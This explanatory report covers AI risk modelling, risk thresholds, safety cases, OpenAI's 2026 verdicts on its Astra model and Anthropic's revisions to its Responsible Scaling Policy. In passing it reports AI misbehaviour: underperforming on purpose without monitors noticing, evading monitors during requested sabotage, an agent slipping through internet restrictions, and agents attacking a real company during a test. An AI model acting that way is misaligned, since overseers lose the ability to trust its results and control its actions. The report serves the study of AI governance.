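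The mean can also depend almost entirely on one extreme value. In the misuse example without AI, suppose the chance of success is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 10%. The mean is 3.7%, which gives 0.074 successful attacks a year, and 90% of that comes from the 10% case. If 10% is a real possibility, an analyst who uses only the central value of 1% will get 0.02 attacks a year, which understates the expected number almost fourfold. But 10% may just be the highest number a cautious expert was willing to write down, in which case the 0.074 mostly reflects that expert's caution.

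### Checking a model without a catastrophe

In September 2026 Jackson and colleagues published the problems that a workshop of 22 experts identified in AI risk modelling. The most serious is validation. An insurer can compare a flood model with flood records, but nobody has such records for AI catastrophes, which the models exist to help prevent. Jackson and colleagues conclude that nobody can show that such a model is valid until it has been tested against outcomes, and the workshop found no way around this.

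Analysts can check parts of a model, for example by using a trial to test a single link. The laboratory trial of novices conflicts with any model that assumes mid-2025 AI made novices five times as successful, but not with one that assumes a doubling. Analysts can also check whether the same inputs matter most when they use different experts' estimates. A model that fails this check is unreliable, but one that passes may still be consistently wrong.

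*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* proposes a harder test, in which analysts give a model only the information available before a known attack and check whether it would have predicted the attack. Murray and colleagues add that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly loss figures don't change, its builders should review it. These tests work much better for cybercrime, which has many incidents, than for pandemics or loss of control. Even for cybercrime, loss estimates vary widely between sources. The baseline is also disappearing, because once most attackers use AI, nobody can observe what they would have achieved without it.

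Most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, although an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Going from five inputs to ten raises the number of possible pairwise correlations from 10 to 45, so a more detailed risk model needs many more estimates that nobody has good data for. The workshop's participants doubted that the extra detail is worth having when the data are this poor.

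They also discussed using AI models in place of scarce human experts, as SaferAI did. This is somewhat circular, because the models would be estimating the danger of systems like themselves. A model that recognises the exercise as a safety assessment might also distort its answers. Human experts are biased too, but AI models come from the same few developers, so their biases may be more alike.

### When nobody believes the total

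A scenario model can be useful even if its total risk estimate is wrong by a factor of ten. If two experts disagree about the risk of a biological attack, they can compare their inputs and may find that they agree about everything except the chance that an attempt succeeds. That tells them what to argue about and tells a funder which experiment to pay for. The model can also reveal a bottleneck, such as a step that nearly every attacker fails, where a small improvement in AI would matter more than a large improvement at other steps.

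The workshop's participants suggested building several models with different assumptions and looking for agreement in their rankings. Suppose annual damage is $1 billion in one model and $20 billion in another, but in both, securing hospitals prevents more of it than training staff to spot phishing. That agreement supports securing hospitals first better than either total does, provided the two models don't share a mistake. To rank measures that block different routes, an analyst needs to know how much risk each route carries relative to the others. Halving the risk on one route reduces total risk more than closing another route only if the first carries more than twice the risk of the second.

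Limits on absolute risk are harder to apply. Because no set of scenarios covers everything, the participants thought that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds on risk. If the estimates for the included scenarios are sound, a lower bound can show that a risk is above a limit but not that it is below one. A developer has to show that the risk is below the limit to argue that its AI model is safe enough to release.

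## How developers and regulators reach a verdict on risk

Most frontier safety frameworks define their risk limits by what a model can do, and some laws start from how much computing went into its training. Developers rarely express a limit as a probability of harm. To interpret a published verdict such as "low" or "High", a reader needs to know which kind of limit it is based on.

### Limits on compute, capability and risk

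*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of threshold. One is a compute threshold, which is based on the computing power used in training. The EU's AI Act, for example, classifies a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer can calculate this number before training starts, so compute is a convenient first filter, but it is a very rough guide to danger.

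A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, such as finding unknown security flaws without help. Capability is a better guide to risk than compute, though the harm also depends on attackers, safeguards and society's defences. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. Under American aviation rules, for example, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

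In principle a risk threshold is the best of the three, because risk is what people care about. It also lets a developer measure the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same unit, and so spend its safety budget where it prevents the most harm. A developer that sets the limit in advance will also find it harder to decide later that whatever risk it has found is acceptable.

Estimating the risk is the difficult part. In the earlier misuse example, 20 groups whose attempts each had a 1% chance of success produced 0.02 successful biological attacks a year. Suppose a regulator allows a model to add at most 0.01 attacks a year. The model reaches that limit when its help raises the chance of success from 1% to 1.5%, so the developer could set its capability threshold there and look for a test that detects that much help. But if there are actually 40 groups, the same threshold lets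 the model add 0.02 attacks a year, twice the limit.

Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model. Risk estimates should inform both steps without determining either. A company could even keep a capability threshold that seems too lax given its own risk estimates, if it had good reason to distrust those estimates or if the capability had large benefits.

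This is sensible while estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten, but it gives up much of the protection against motivated reasoning. A developer that wants to release a model can nearly always find a reason to distrust an estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest partial remedies. Crossing a risk threshold could require a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests. Different assessors could also estimate different steps of a scenario, which would make it harder for anyone to manipulate the overall estimate.

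AI regulators can't just copy another industry's limit on risk, because those limits vary widely. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable frequency ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate people to set the limit for AI, since it determines how much risk the public should bear for AI's benefits.

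### From test scores to a word

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model's biological and chemical capability as High but not Critical. A model rated High could give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. One rated Critical could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole engineering process without a human.

OpenAI assumed that a novice's main obstacle is practical laboratory skill, and gave Astra four tests of that skill. OpenAI based its "indicative thresholds" on the scores of human experts, and set most of them at the level only the top fifth of experts reach. Because Astra refuses many questions about biology, OpenAI also calculated a score that counts refusals as successes.

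| Test | Threshold | Score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Fixing errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Fixing errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four thresholds, but the third only because of the refusals. OpenAI is considering retiring two of the tests because they may no longer distinguish between strong models. As a precaution, it treats Astra as High, but says further laboratory trials may change that. This is plausible because exam scores carried over poorly to the laboratory in the trial of novices.

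To decide whether Astra was Critical, OpenAI used four other tests, in which the model predicts the results of experiments on proteins and viruses. Astra scored below the threshold on all four, so OpenAI concluded that it need not treat the model as Critical. This conclusion is weaker than the other one because OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary, and three of the thresholds rest partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. OpenAI also warns that a model may be able to do more than its test scores show.

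On one of the older tests it is replacing, some interim versions of the model inferred from the name of a software setting that each question had a single right answer. Astra then scored zero on that test, where its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.6%.

The verdict also depends on the assumption that Astra performed as well as it could. OpenAI reports that the model can deliberately underperform without its monitors detecting it, at least when researchers tell it to. This makes a low score on the biology tests less reassuring, though it isn't evidence that Astra underperformed on them.

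Outside organisations supplied questions and data for these tests, while OpenAI chose the thresholds and reached the verdict. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The levels "High" and "Critical" describe a model's capability and have no probability attached. Koessler and colleagues noted that OpenAI called these levels risk thresholds in an earlier version, although it defined them by what a model could do.

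Anthropic, whose policy has provided for Risk Reports since February 2026, rates the risk from its own models. It rated the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) as "very low" in the system card for Claude Opus 5 in July, and as "low" in the card for Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Readers can't tell from those words alone how much the risk changed. If "very low" meant a chance below 0.1% and "low" meant 0.1% to 1%, the rating would change whether the chance rose from 0.09% to 0.11% or from 0.001% to 0.9%. The rating could also change because better tests had exposed a problem that the older model shared, in which case the new model might be no more dangerous.

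### What followed from "Critical"

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the company's other verdict on Astra on 1 September: it was OpenAI's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal.

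Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, the model found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and went from an ordinary user's rights to full control of a hardened operating system.

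The definition of Critical requires success against "many" critical systems. OpenAI's published examples mostly involve one browser and one operating system, so it had to extrapolate. Erring toward Critical is reasonable, because wasting time and money on a mistaken Critical rating is less harmful than leaving a dangerous model with weaker safeguards by mistakenly rating it High.

OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards before a High model is released. It requires them for a Critical model during development too, even if the company never plans to release the model. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level, so it extended its monitoring to all use of Astra that involved tools, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). When the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security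 boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

OpenAI also paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. The threshold was not the only cause of these delays. The breach of Hugging Face had already forced OpenAI to rebuild its training systems, and it would probably have paused some work whatever level Astra had reached.

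OpenAI released Astra two days after announcing the Critical rating, and at first limited Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. It justified the release with a second verdict, that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", but gave no figure for the remaining risk.

Some of the evidence for that second verdict is good. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol targeted off-limits systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But if an attacker could make five independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 36% of the time. The verdict therefore also depends on the filters and monitoring around the model.

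Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. It includes less incriminating information in its written reasoning, and it can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when researchers ask it to attempt sabotage. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

### Building a safety case

A developer that says its safeguards are sufficient should be able to explain why. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, so a safety case still needs a threshold for acceptable risk.

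An invented case for a training run might have these parts:

- Claim: the chance that the model harms an outside organisation during the run is below one in 1,000.
- Argument: to do harm, the model would have to get out of its sandbox (the sealed environment where it trains), and the monitors would have to miss it.
- Evidence: in 300 realistic escape attempts the sandbox never failed, which puts its failure rate below about 1%. The monitors missed 2% of staged escapes. Together these give a chance of about one in 5,000.
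- Defeaters: reasons the argument might be wrong even if the evidence is accurate. The finished model may be better at escaping than the version in the tests, or one software fault might disable the sandbox and the monitors together.

Developers writing a safety case have to answer each defeater with more evidence, change the safeguards, or admit that the doubt remains, but it is easy to leave a defeater out. thezvi recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that in September 2026 one of OpenAI's agents got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. Until then, a safety case that relied on tests of every other route out would have looked complete.

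Later that month OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody planned. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover training but not the later use of the model. They recommend, among other things, that developers:

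- avoid rewarding models for cheating on their tasks, and penalise attempts to hack the test environment;
- track how often models recognise a test, and set a level at which this blocks further progress;
- attack their own sandboxes with versions of the model from the same training run;
- store records of what agents did in a form that nobody can edit;
- set up live monitoring that alerts staff and pauses the run automatically.

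These are mostly lists of safeguards and evidence. A safety case also needs an argument that connects them to an acceptable level of risk, and this argument is harder to write. The blogger thezvi thought the proposals would be far ahead of current practice if OpenAI fully implemented them, but did not know whether they would be enough.

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. Its Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and the board's committee oversees them. Both bodies are part of OpenAI, so outsiders still have to trust the company's interpretation of its own evidence.

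Reviewers can express their confidence in several ways. They can count how many defeaters the author has answered, such as eight out of ten. This helps track progress, but it doesn't mean that the probability of safety is 80%, and an author who thought of only two defeaters and answered both would get a perfect score. Reviewers can also use belief and plausibility, which represent gaps in the evidence as ignorance, or give a probability that the argument is sound.

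That last probability can matter more than anything in the argument. Suppose a reviewer is 95% sure that the invented case is sound, and thinks the chance of harm would be 10% if it isn't. The overall chance is then

0.95 × 0.0002 + 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 0.5%

This is 26 times the case's estimate of one in 5,000, and five times the limit stated in its claim. Almost all of it comes from the reviewer's doubt, so running more escape attempts of the same kind would hardly change the result, but a serious search for missing defeaters might.

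### What the EU Code asks for

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers of the most advanced models can meet their duties under the AI Act. Developers that sign it agree to model each systemic risk and estimate its probability and severity. The estimate can be a number, a band or a description.

They also agree to say in advance how much risk they will accept. For each risk they define tiers, usually in terms of capabilities, and explain why the risk at a given tier would be acceptable with the planned safeguards, allowing a margin for error. If they can't conclude that the risk is acceptable, they must not go ahead until they have reduced it. This is close to what Koessler and colleagues recommended, which was to base decisions mainly on capabilities and use risk estimates as support.

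The Code requires "state of the art" risk modelling but, as Jackson and colleagues point out, does not define it, and experts disagree on what it means. One developer could use a simulation with 50 expert estimates per scenario, and another could use bands that each cover a factor of ten. Both could claim to comply, even if they reached very different verdicts on similar AI models. Leaving the term undefined has an advantage, since a method fixed in 2025 might already be obsolete. But it also requires someone at the regulator who can tell a good risk model from a poor one.

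The legal test can also differ from a company's own. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which applies to models covered by the AI Act, uses the law's compute thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* doesn't use those thresholds and may define catastrophic risk differently, so the company can hold one model to two standards.

### Low risk on top of what?

A verdict can cover the total risk (absolute risk) or only what one model or developer adds to existing risk (marginal risk). Koessler and colleagues think marginal risk is usually the better choice where AI makes an existing danger worse, as with cyberattacks. They add that marginal risk should still be measured in absolute units, because the same percentage rise means far more deaths from heart attacks than from shark attacks.

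Suppose the chance of some catastrophe is 0.1% a year, and five developers each release a model that adds 0.1 percentage points. Each developer calls its marginal risk "low" if it is below 0.15 points. The last column gives the verdict of a regulator that limits the total annual risk to 0.35%.

| Developer | Risk before release | Marginal risk | Developer's verdict | Risk after release | Regulator's verdict |
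|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 0.1 points | Low | 0.2% | Within the limit |
| B | 0.2% | 0.1 points | Low | 0.3% | Within the limit |
| C | 0.3% | 0.1 points | Low | 0.4% | Over the limit |
| D | 0.4% | 0.1 points | Low | 0.5% | Over the limit |
| E | 0.5% | 0.1 points | Low | 0.6% | Over the limit |

All five verdicts are correct by the developers' own definition, but together the five models have raised the risk to six times its earlier level. If each developer releases another model with the same effect the next year, the risk will reach 1.1%, even though all ten models will have been rated "low".

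The result can be worse when the models are substitutes. Suppose any one of the five would give attackers all the help they could use, raising the risk from 0.1% to 0.6%. If each developer assumes that the others will release anyway, each calculates that its own marginal risk is zero. All five release, and the risk rises by half a percentage point, but no developer's assessment includes that increase. Koessler and colleagues warn that such reasoning can lead each company to behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to. They say that whoever sets a threshold must define the baseline clearly, including whether it contains competitors' models and the developer's own earlier ones.

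An absolute limit also has a flaw. Once C has pushed the total over the limit, a strict regulator would have to block the next model even if it added no risk, which would not make anyone safer. A regulator could instead set a limit on total risk and divide what remains above the starting risk among the developers. With a limit of 0.35% and a starting risk of 0.1%, each of the five developers could add 0.05 percentage points, half of what each added in the example. But they would argue about the shares, and a sixth developer would want one too. No single company can run such a scheme, because it can't see how much risk the others are adding.

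Developers already account for their rivals in their policies. OpenAI said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. That condition is easier to meet once the baseline includes the rival's system, because attackers whom OpenAI turned away could already get help from that system.

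## Reading a policy change clause by clause

Whether a developer has to hold back a dangerous model can depend on one footnote that no news report mentions, so an analyst has to compare the old and new policies side by side to find out what changed. Working through the old text first is best, because a deleted clause doesn't appear in the new one. Developers sometimes publish marked-up comparisons, but mainly for small updates. Anthropic (2026) provides one each for versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy but none for version 3.0, which was a complete rewrite.

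For each clause that differs, the analyst asks five questions of both versions:

- What triggers it? It may be a test result, a date, a rival's release or somebody's opinion.
- What does it require? "Pause training" is a much heavier duty than "make a significant effort".
- Who judges whether the trigger has occurred and whether the company has done enough?
- Who can waive or amend it?
- What does a breach cost, and would anyone outside the company notice one?

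Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had a rule for when a model needed stronger protection against theft than the company could yet provide. If another model still in training became as capable, Anthropic had to pause that training until the protection was in place. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, judged whether the protection was good enough. The board could amend the rule after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that also received the company's safety reports. The policy named no penalty for a breach, so the consequences would have been embarrassment, complaints from staff and perhaps the attention of regulators.

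Clauses fall into three kinds. A binding clause commits the company to a specific act whatever its rivals do. A conditional clause depends on what other developers do, such as whether they have adopted similar safeguards. An aspirational clause sets a goal that the company may miss without breaking a commitment. In a voluntary policy, even a binding clause holds only until the company amends it. And a firm promise to pause has little effect if the condition for pausing will almost never be met.

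### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. The table compares it with version 2.2, which had been in force since May 2025. By then Anthropic used its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) as names for sets of safeguards. ASL-3 protects against misuse and against model theft by criminals and most other non-state attackers. ASL-4, which Anthropic never fully defined, was supposed to add protection against theft by states.

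| Clause | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 | Kind of clause in version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or deployment past a threshold without the required safeguards | Delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all close rivals have strong safeguards | Conditional |
| Escape clause | Anthropic might lower its requirements if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards | No separate clause, but the board and the Trust must approve a decision that relies heavily on what rivals are doing | Binding |
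| Security | ASL-3 now, ASL-4 at higher thresholds | Keep ASL-3; protection against states becomes a recommendation to the whole industry | Binding for ASL-3, aspirational above it |
| AI research threshold | Two: replacing an entry-level researcher, and doubling the pace of AI progress | One: doubling the pace of AI progress | Mostly aspirational |
| Risk categories | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; AI research; cyberattacks under assessment | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research | Sets the scope of the other clauses |
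| Risk Reports | Separate reports on capabilities and safeguards, with public summaries | A public report on overall risk every three to six months | Binding |
| Roadmap | None | A public list of safety goals | Binding to publish, aspirational to achieve |
| Outside review | A yearly check on procedures | The same check, plus a full review of some Risk Reports | Binding, but the full review has a narrow trigger |

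In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards. It cut back only what it had promised to do later about more capable models.

### When Anthropic must still delay

thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that almost all mainstream coverage presented the rewrite as Anthropic walking back its core safety promises. The *Wall Street Journal* headline was "Anthropic Dials Back AI Safety Commitments". This is broadly right, because Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy a model that could cause a catastrophe until its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, and version 3.0 contains no such general promise.

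An appendix to version 3.0 still requires Anthropic to delay "highly capable" models in two situations. For now, "highly capable" means able to compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model, it must delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It must also delay if it has strong evidence that all its close rivals can make that argument and its own safeguards are worse than theirs.

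The next table applies both versions to five situations. In each of them, Anthropic lacks the safeguards that version 2.2 would have required.

| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead with a highly capable model | Pause | Delay while the lead lasts |
| All close rivals have such models and strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
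| A rival is about to pass the threshold with much weaker safeguards | Pause, unless Anthropic lowers its requirements | No duty to delay |
| Anthropic and a rival are level, and nobody outside the rival knows how good its safeguards are | Pause | No duty to delay |
| A model could help experts design new biological weapons but is not "highly capable" | Pause | No duty to delay |

The fourth situation, in which several developers are close together and cannot inspect each other's security, matters most because it is the usual one. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to pause unless it had evidence that a rival was behaving badly. Under version 3.0, it may go ahead unless it has evidence that its rivals are behaving well or are far behind. Williams and Freund describe the same reversal as a change of starting point, from strong safeguards that Anthropic might relax to weaker ones that it might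 strengthen. Anthropic says it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions for a delay apply.

In the first situation, a rival that catches up releases Anthropic from its duty even if Anthropic's model is no safer than before. The fifth situation is easy to overlook because the policy defines "highly capable" elsewhere, under the rules for outside review. Anthropic would still have to provide some protection in that situation, since version 3.0 commits it to safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 across more kinds of use.

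The word "pause" in the middle column also needs a qualification. Version 2.2 set out detailed steps only for a model that lacked ASL-3 safeguards, which Anthropic had already activated in May 2025. For the higher thresholds, Anthropic mostly said that it expected to require ASL-4 and would describe that standard later. It could have technically kept its promise by writing an ASL-4 standard that was easy to meet. Anthropic (2026), in its announcement of version 3.0, says that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

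### Thresholds that moved

A company can also weaken a duty by changing what triggers it. Version 2.2 had two thresholds for AI research. A model crossed the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the higher one if it led to two years of ordinary progress in a single year. Anthropic estimated that the computing power used to train leading models had grown by a factor of 4.2 a year, and that better algorithms and improvements after training contributed further factors of 2.8 and 3. Multiplied together, these give a factor of about 35 a year. Two years' progress in one year therefore means a factor of 35², or about 1,200, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

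Version 3.0 kept only the higher threshold, removing a clause that was close to taking effect. Crossing the lower threshold would have required an "affirmative case", a written argument showing that Anthropic had reduced the risk from models with harmful aims to an acceptable level. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold. It conceded that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out and that the decision was more subjective than it would like.

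The loss is smaller than the timing suggests, because Anthropic had already begun to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by its strongest models, and the Risk Reports continue that analysis. But the policy change removed the standard the analysis had to meet. A Risk Report must explain whether the benefits of Anthropic's models justify their risks, and a company could conclude that they do even when the risk is high.

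In April, version 3.1 clarified that "two years in one" means doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve, not doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic called this a minor update. If a shortage of computing power limits progress, researchers could become twice as productive without doubling the pace of improvement, so the clarified threshold is probably harder to reach.

The wording of the biological thresholds also changed. In version 2.2, a model crossed the lower threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic science education obtain and use a weapon. Version 3.0 adds that the weapon must have serious potential for catastrophic damage. It also adds a condition to the higher threshold, that the possible damage must be far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic revised the higher threshold again in May.

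Version 2.2 also compared what beginners could do with a model's help to what they could have done with the online resources of 2023. The new definitions don't include a baseline year. If Anthropic compares each model with whatever is available at the time, including other AI models, each one will seem to add little. The same thing happened in the example of the five invented developers, who each rated their own marginal risk "low".

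The list no longer includes cyberattacks or radiological and nuclear weapons. Version 2.2 had no cyber threshold, but it committed Anthropic to testing whether models could carry out sophisticated attacks. Williams and Freund found no explanation for the removal and suggest that Anthropic may no longer expect these risks to reach catastrophic size. Within about two months, Claude Mythos Preview had completed the AI Security Institute's simulated attack, which made that view look doubtful. Anthropic still tests its models' hacking skills, but no threshold in version 3.0 depends on the results.

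The sabotage clause is new. It covers an AI system that people rely on so heavily, and that has so much access, that it could secretly raise the odds of a later catastrophe, for example by tampering with how the company trains its next model. In its Risk Reports, Anthropic must describe this danger and how it monitors for it. The policy again only recommends that the industry make a strong argument that the sabotage will not happen.

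### Who judges

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make most decisions. Version 2.2 required them to tell the board and the Trust before going ahead, whereas version 3.0 requires them to do so promptly after approving a Risk Report. But if they justify a decision largely by arguing that rivals impose similar risks, the board and the Trust must now explicitly approve that decision. In that case, the Risk Report must also describe the rivals' safeguards and what Anthropic has done to encourage regulation. Anthropic also commits to saying when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if their marginal risk is small.

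Outside reviewers have a limited role. Anthropic must commission a full review only when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and omits information that a safety researcher would consider important. People inside Anthropic or on its board or Trust decide whether the omissions meet that standard. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company. They can publish their disagreements, but they can't block a release. When Anthropic published version 3.0 of the policy, none of its models required such a review.

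Two months later, version 3.2 gave the Trust the power to request an outside review and to approve the reviewers. Management can therefore no longer decide alone whether outsiders examine its reasoning. The change takes up one sentence in Anthropic's list of updates, and anyone who judges the policy by the February text will miss it. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

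The Roadmap has the weakest sanction. Anthropic grades its own progress and says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it is failing to meet it. By April, it had reported meeting two goals. One was to launch ambitious security research projects, which is much easier than completing them. Anthropic then replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

### What people disagreed about

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it by arguing that nobody can foresee the situation well enough to choose rigid commitments wisely, and that a company that chooses badly is stuck with them. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to conclude that its models were below the thresholds, because admitting otherwise could have forced it to stop work. Anthropic adds that a developer that paused alone would let the least careful companies set the pace and would lose its ability to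 do safety research.

Reading the policy settles most of the dispute over what it promised. Karnofsky's defenders are right that the old promise allowed exceptions. Under a footnote in version 2.2, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to act. However, Williams and Freund report that the first version, in 2023, allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency". They report that Anthropic broadened the exception in the second version, so people who formed their view of the promise in 2023 had read a stricter policy.

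The appendix still requires a delay if Anthropic is well ahead with a highly capable model. Critics also overstate the change when they write, as thezvi does, that Anthropic is now willing to reach the thresholds first unless other companies have explicitly committed to hold back, though this is true in a close race.

Anthropic's claim that one company could not meet the higher requirements alone is harder to check. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which rates security on a scale up to SL5 and calls that top level "currently not possible". But version 3.0 recommends roughly SL4 for its most demanding threshold, and the quotation doesn't show that SL4 is impossible. SL5 is still relevant, because version 2.2 warned that this threshold might need more than ASL-4. A reader cannot tell from either text whether Anthropic found the old standard impossible or too expensive.

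People also disagree about what the old promise was worth, and comparing the texts can't settle that. Williams and Freund were less troubled by its loss partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. Oliver Habryka, one of the critics thezvi quotes, thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he still wants the company held to account for breaking a promise. He says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company's hands. One employee, Evan Hubinger, once dismissed a critic by saying that the conditions for pausing were very clear. Hubinger now says he meant that the policy made clear where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them.

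A promise a company would never have kept doesn't reduce risk, but it can still win the company employees and supporters. People who relied on it have a fair complaint even if version 3.0 leaves the risk unchanged. They also have reason to trust the new commitments less, and if governments and rivals trust them less too, later agreements become harder to reach. thezvi makes this argument while thanking Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its word.

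Anthropic's record before the rewrite gives some support to both sides, since it accepted a real burden when the policy required it but also made the requirement easier. In May 2025 it activated the ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer rule out that a model needed them, and it says the policy pushed it to develop better filters against misuse. In the same month, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude employees with regular access to the systems that process a model's weights. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that the main biological danger came from large numbers of outside users. Habryka set up a prediction market on whether the commitments would ever force Anthropic to pause, and by April 2026 it was close to 0%. thezvi promised to admit error publicly if Anthropic ever paused for a long time at real cost, so its November 2026 delays have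 some bearing on this argument.

The remaining disagreement is about other companies. Williams and Freund count 11 that adopted frameworks after Anthropic did. They hope these companies will copy the Risk Reports and the Roadmap, but fear that some will use version 3.0 as an excuse to drop commitments and offer nothing in return. thezvi expects version 3.0 to encourage those who want to press on regardless. Only the companies' later decisions can show who is right. Even then, a similar clause in another company's policy would not prove that the company followed Anthropic, because OpenAI's exception for rivals came ten months before version 3.0 (Fortune, 2025).

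Williams and Freund were rather negative about the change at first but became more positive, mainly because of the Risk Reports and the Roadmap. They compare three choices for Anthropic: pausing when its policy required it, keeping the promise to pause but using the exit, or dropping the promise openly. They prefer the last because using the exit would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its contribution to the risk was small. But version 3.0 creates the same temptation, since Anthropic can still justify a release that way. The new policy's real advantage is that Anthropic must make the argument in a published report, with the approval of the board and the Trust. Williams and Freund would also like firmer duties, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals.

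### Many edits at OpenAI, and a missing text

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, in October 2026. thezvi compared the two versions and found many edits, most of them improvements in wording. He concluded that the new version was "philosophically and practically similar" to the old one.

OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, such as honesty and minimising harm, and removed passages telling its models to love humanity and be curious. But it did not change the absolute prohibitions or the order of authority, which determines whose instructions a model follows when they conflict. The document also states who can waive a clause. Users can override user-level rules, but root-level rules are at the top and nobody can override them in a conversation.

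OpenAI moved the duty to control side effects and tell the user about them from root level to user level, so a user can now switch it off. It also added a root-level rule that a model should treat its side effects as real even when the task looks like a test, unless explicitly instructed otherwise. Another new section covers supporting human oversight, correction and shutdown. The rule about tests may be the most important edit in the document, because OpenAI's agents attacked a real company during a test in July. It can reduce risk only if OpenAI manages to train models that follow it.

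The number of edits is therefore a poor guide to how much a policy has changed. Anthropic's most important change reversed a default, which takes very few words.

The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was also replacing its Preparedness Framework, because the existing one no longer suited the systems it was building. OpenAI said outside organisations would take part. It had dissolved the team responsible for the framework in July. By the end of November it does not appear to have published a new version, so nobody outside the company can say yet what will change.

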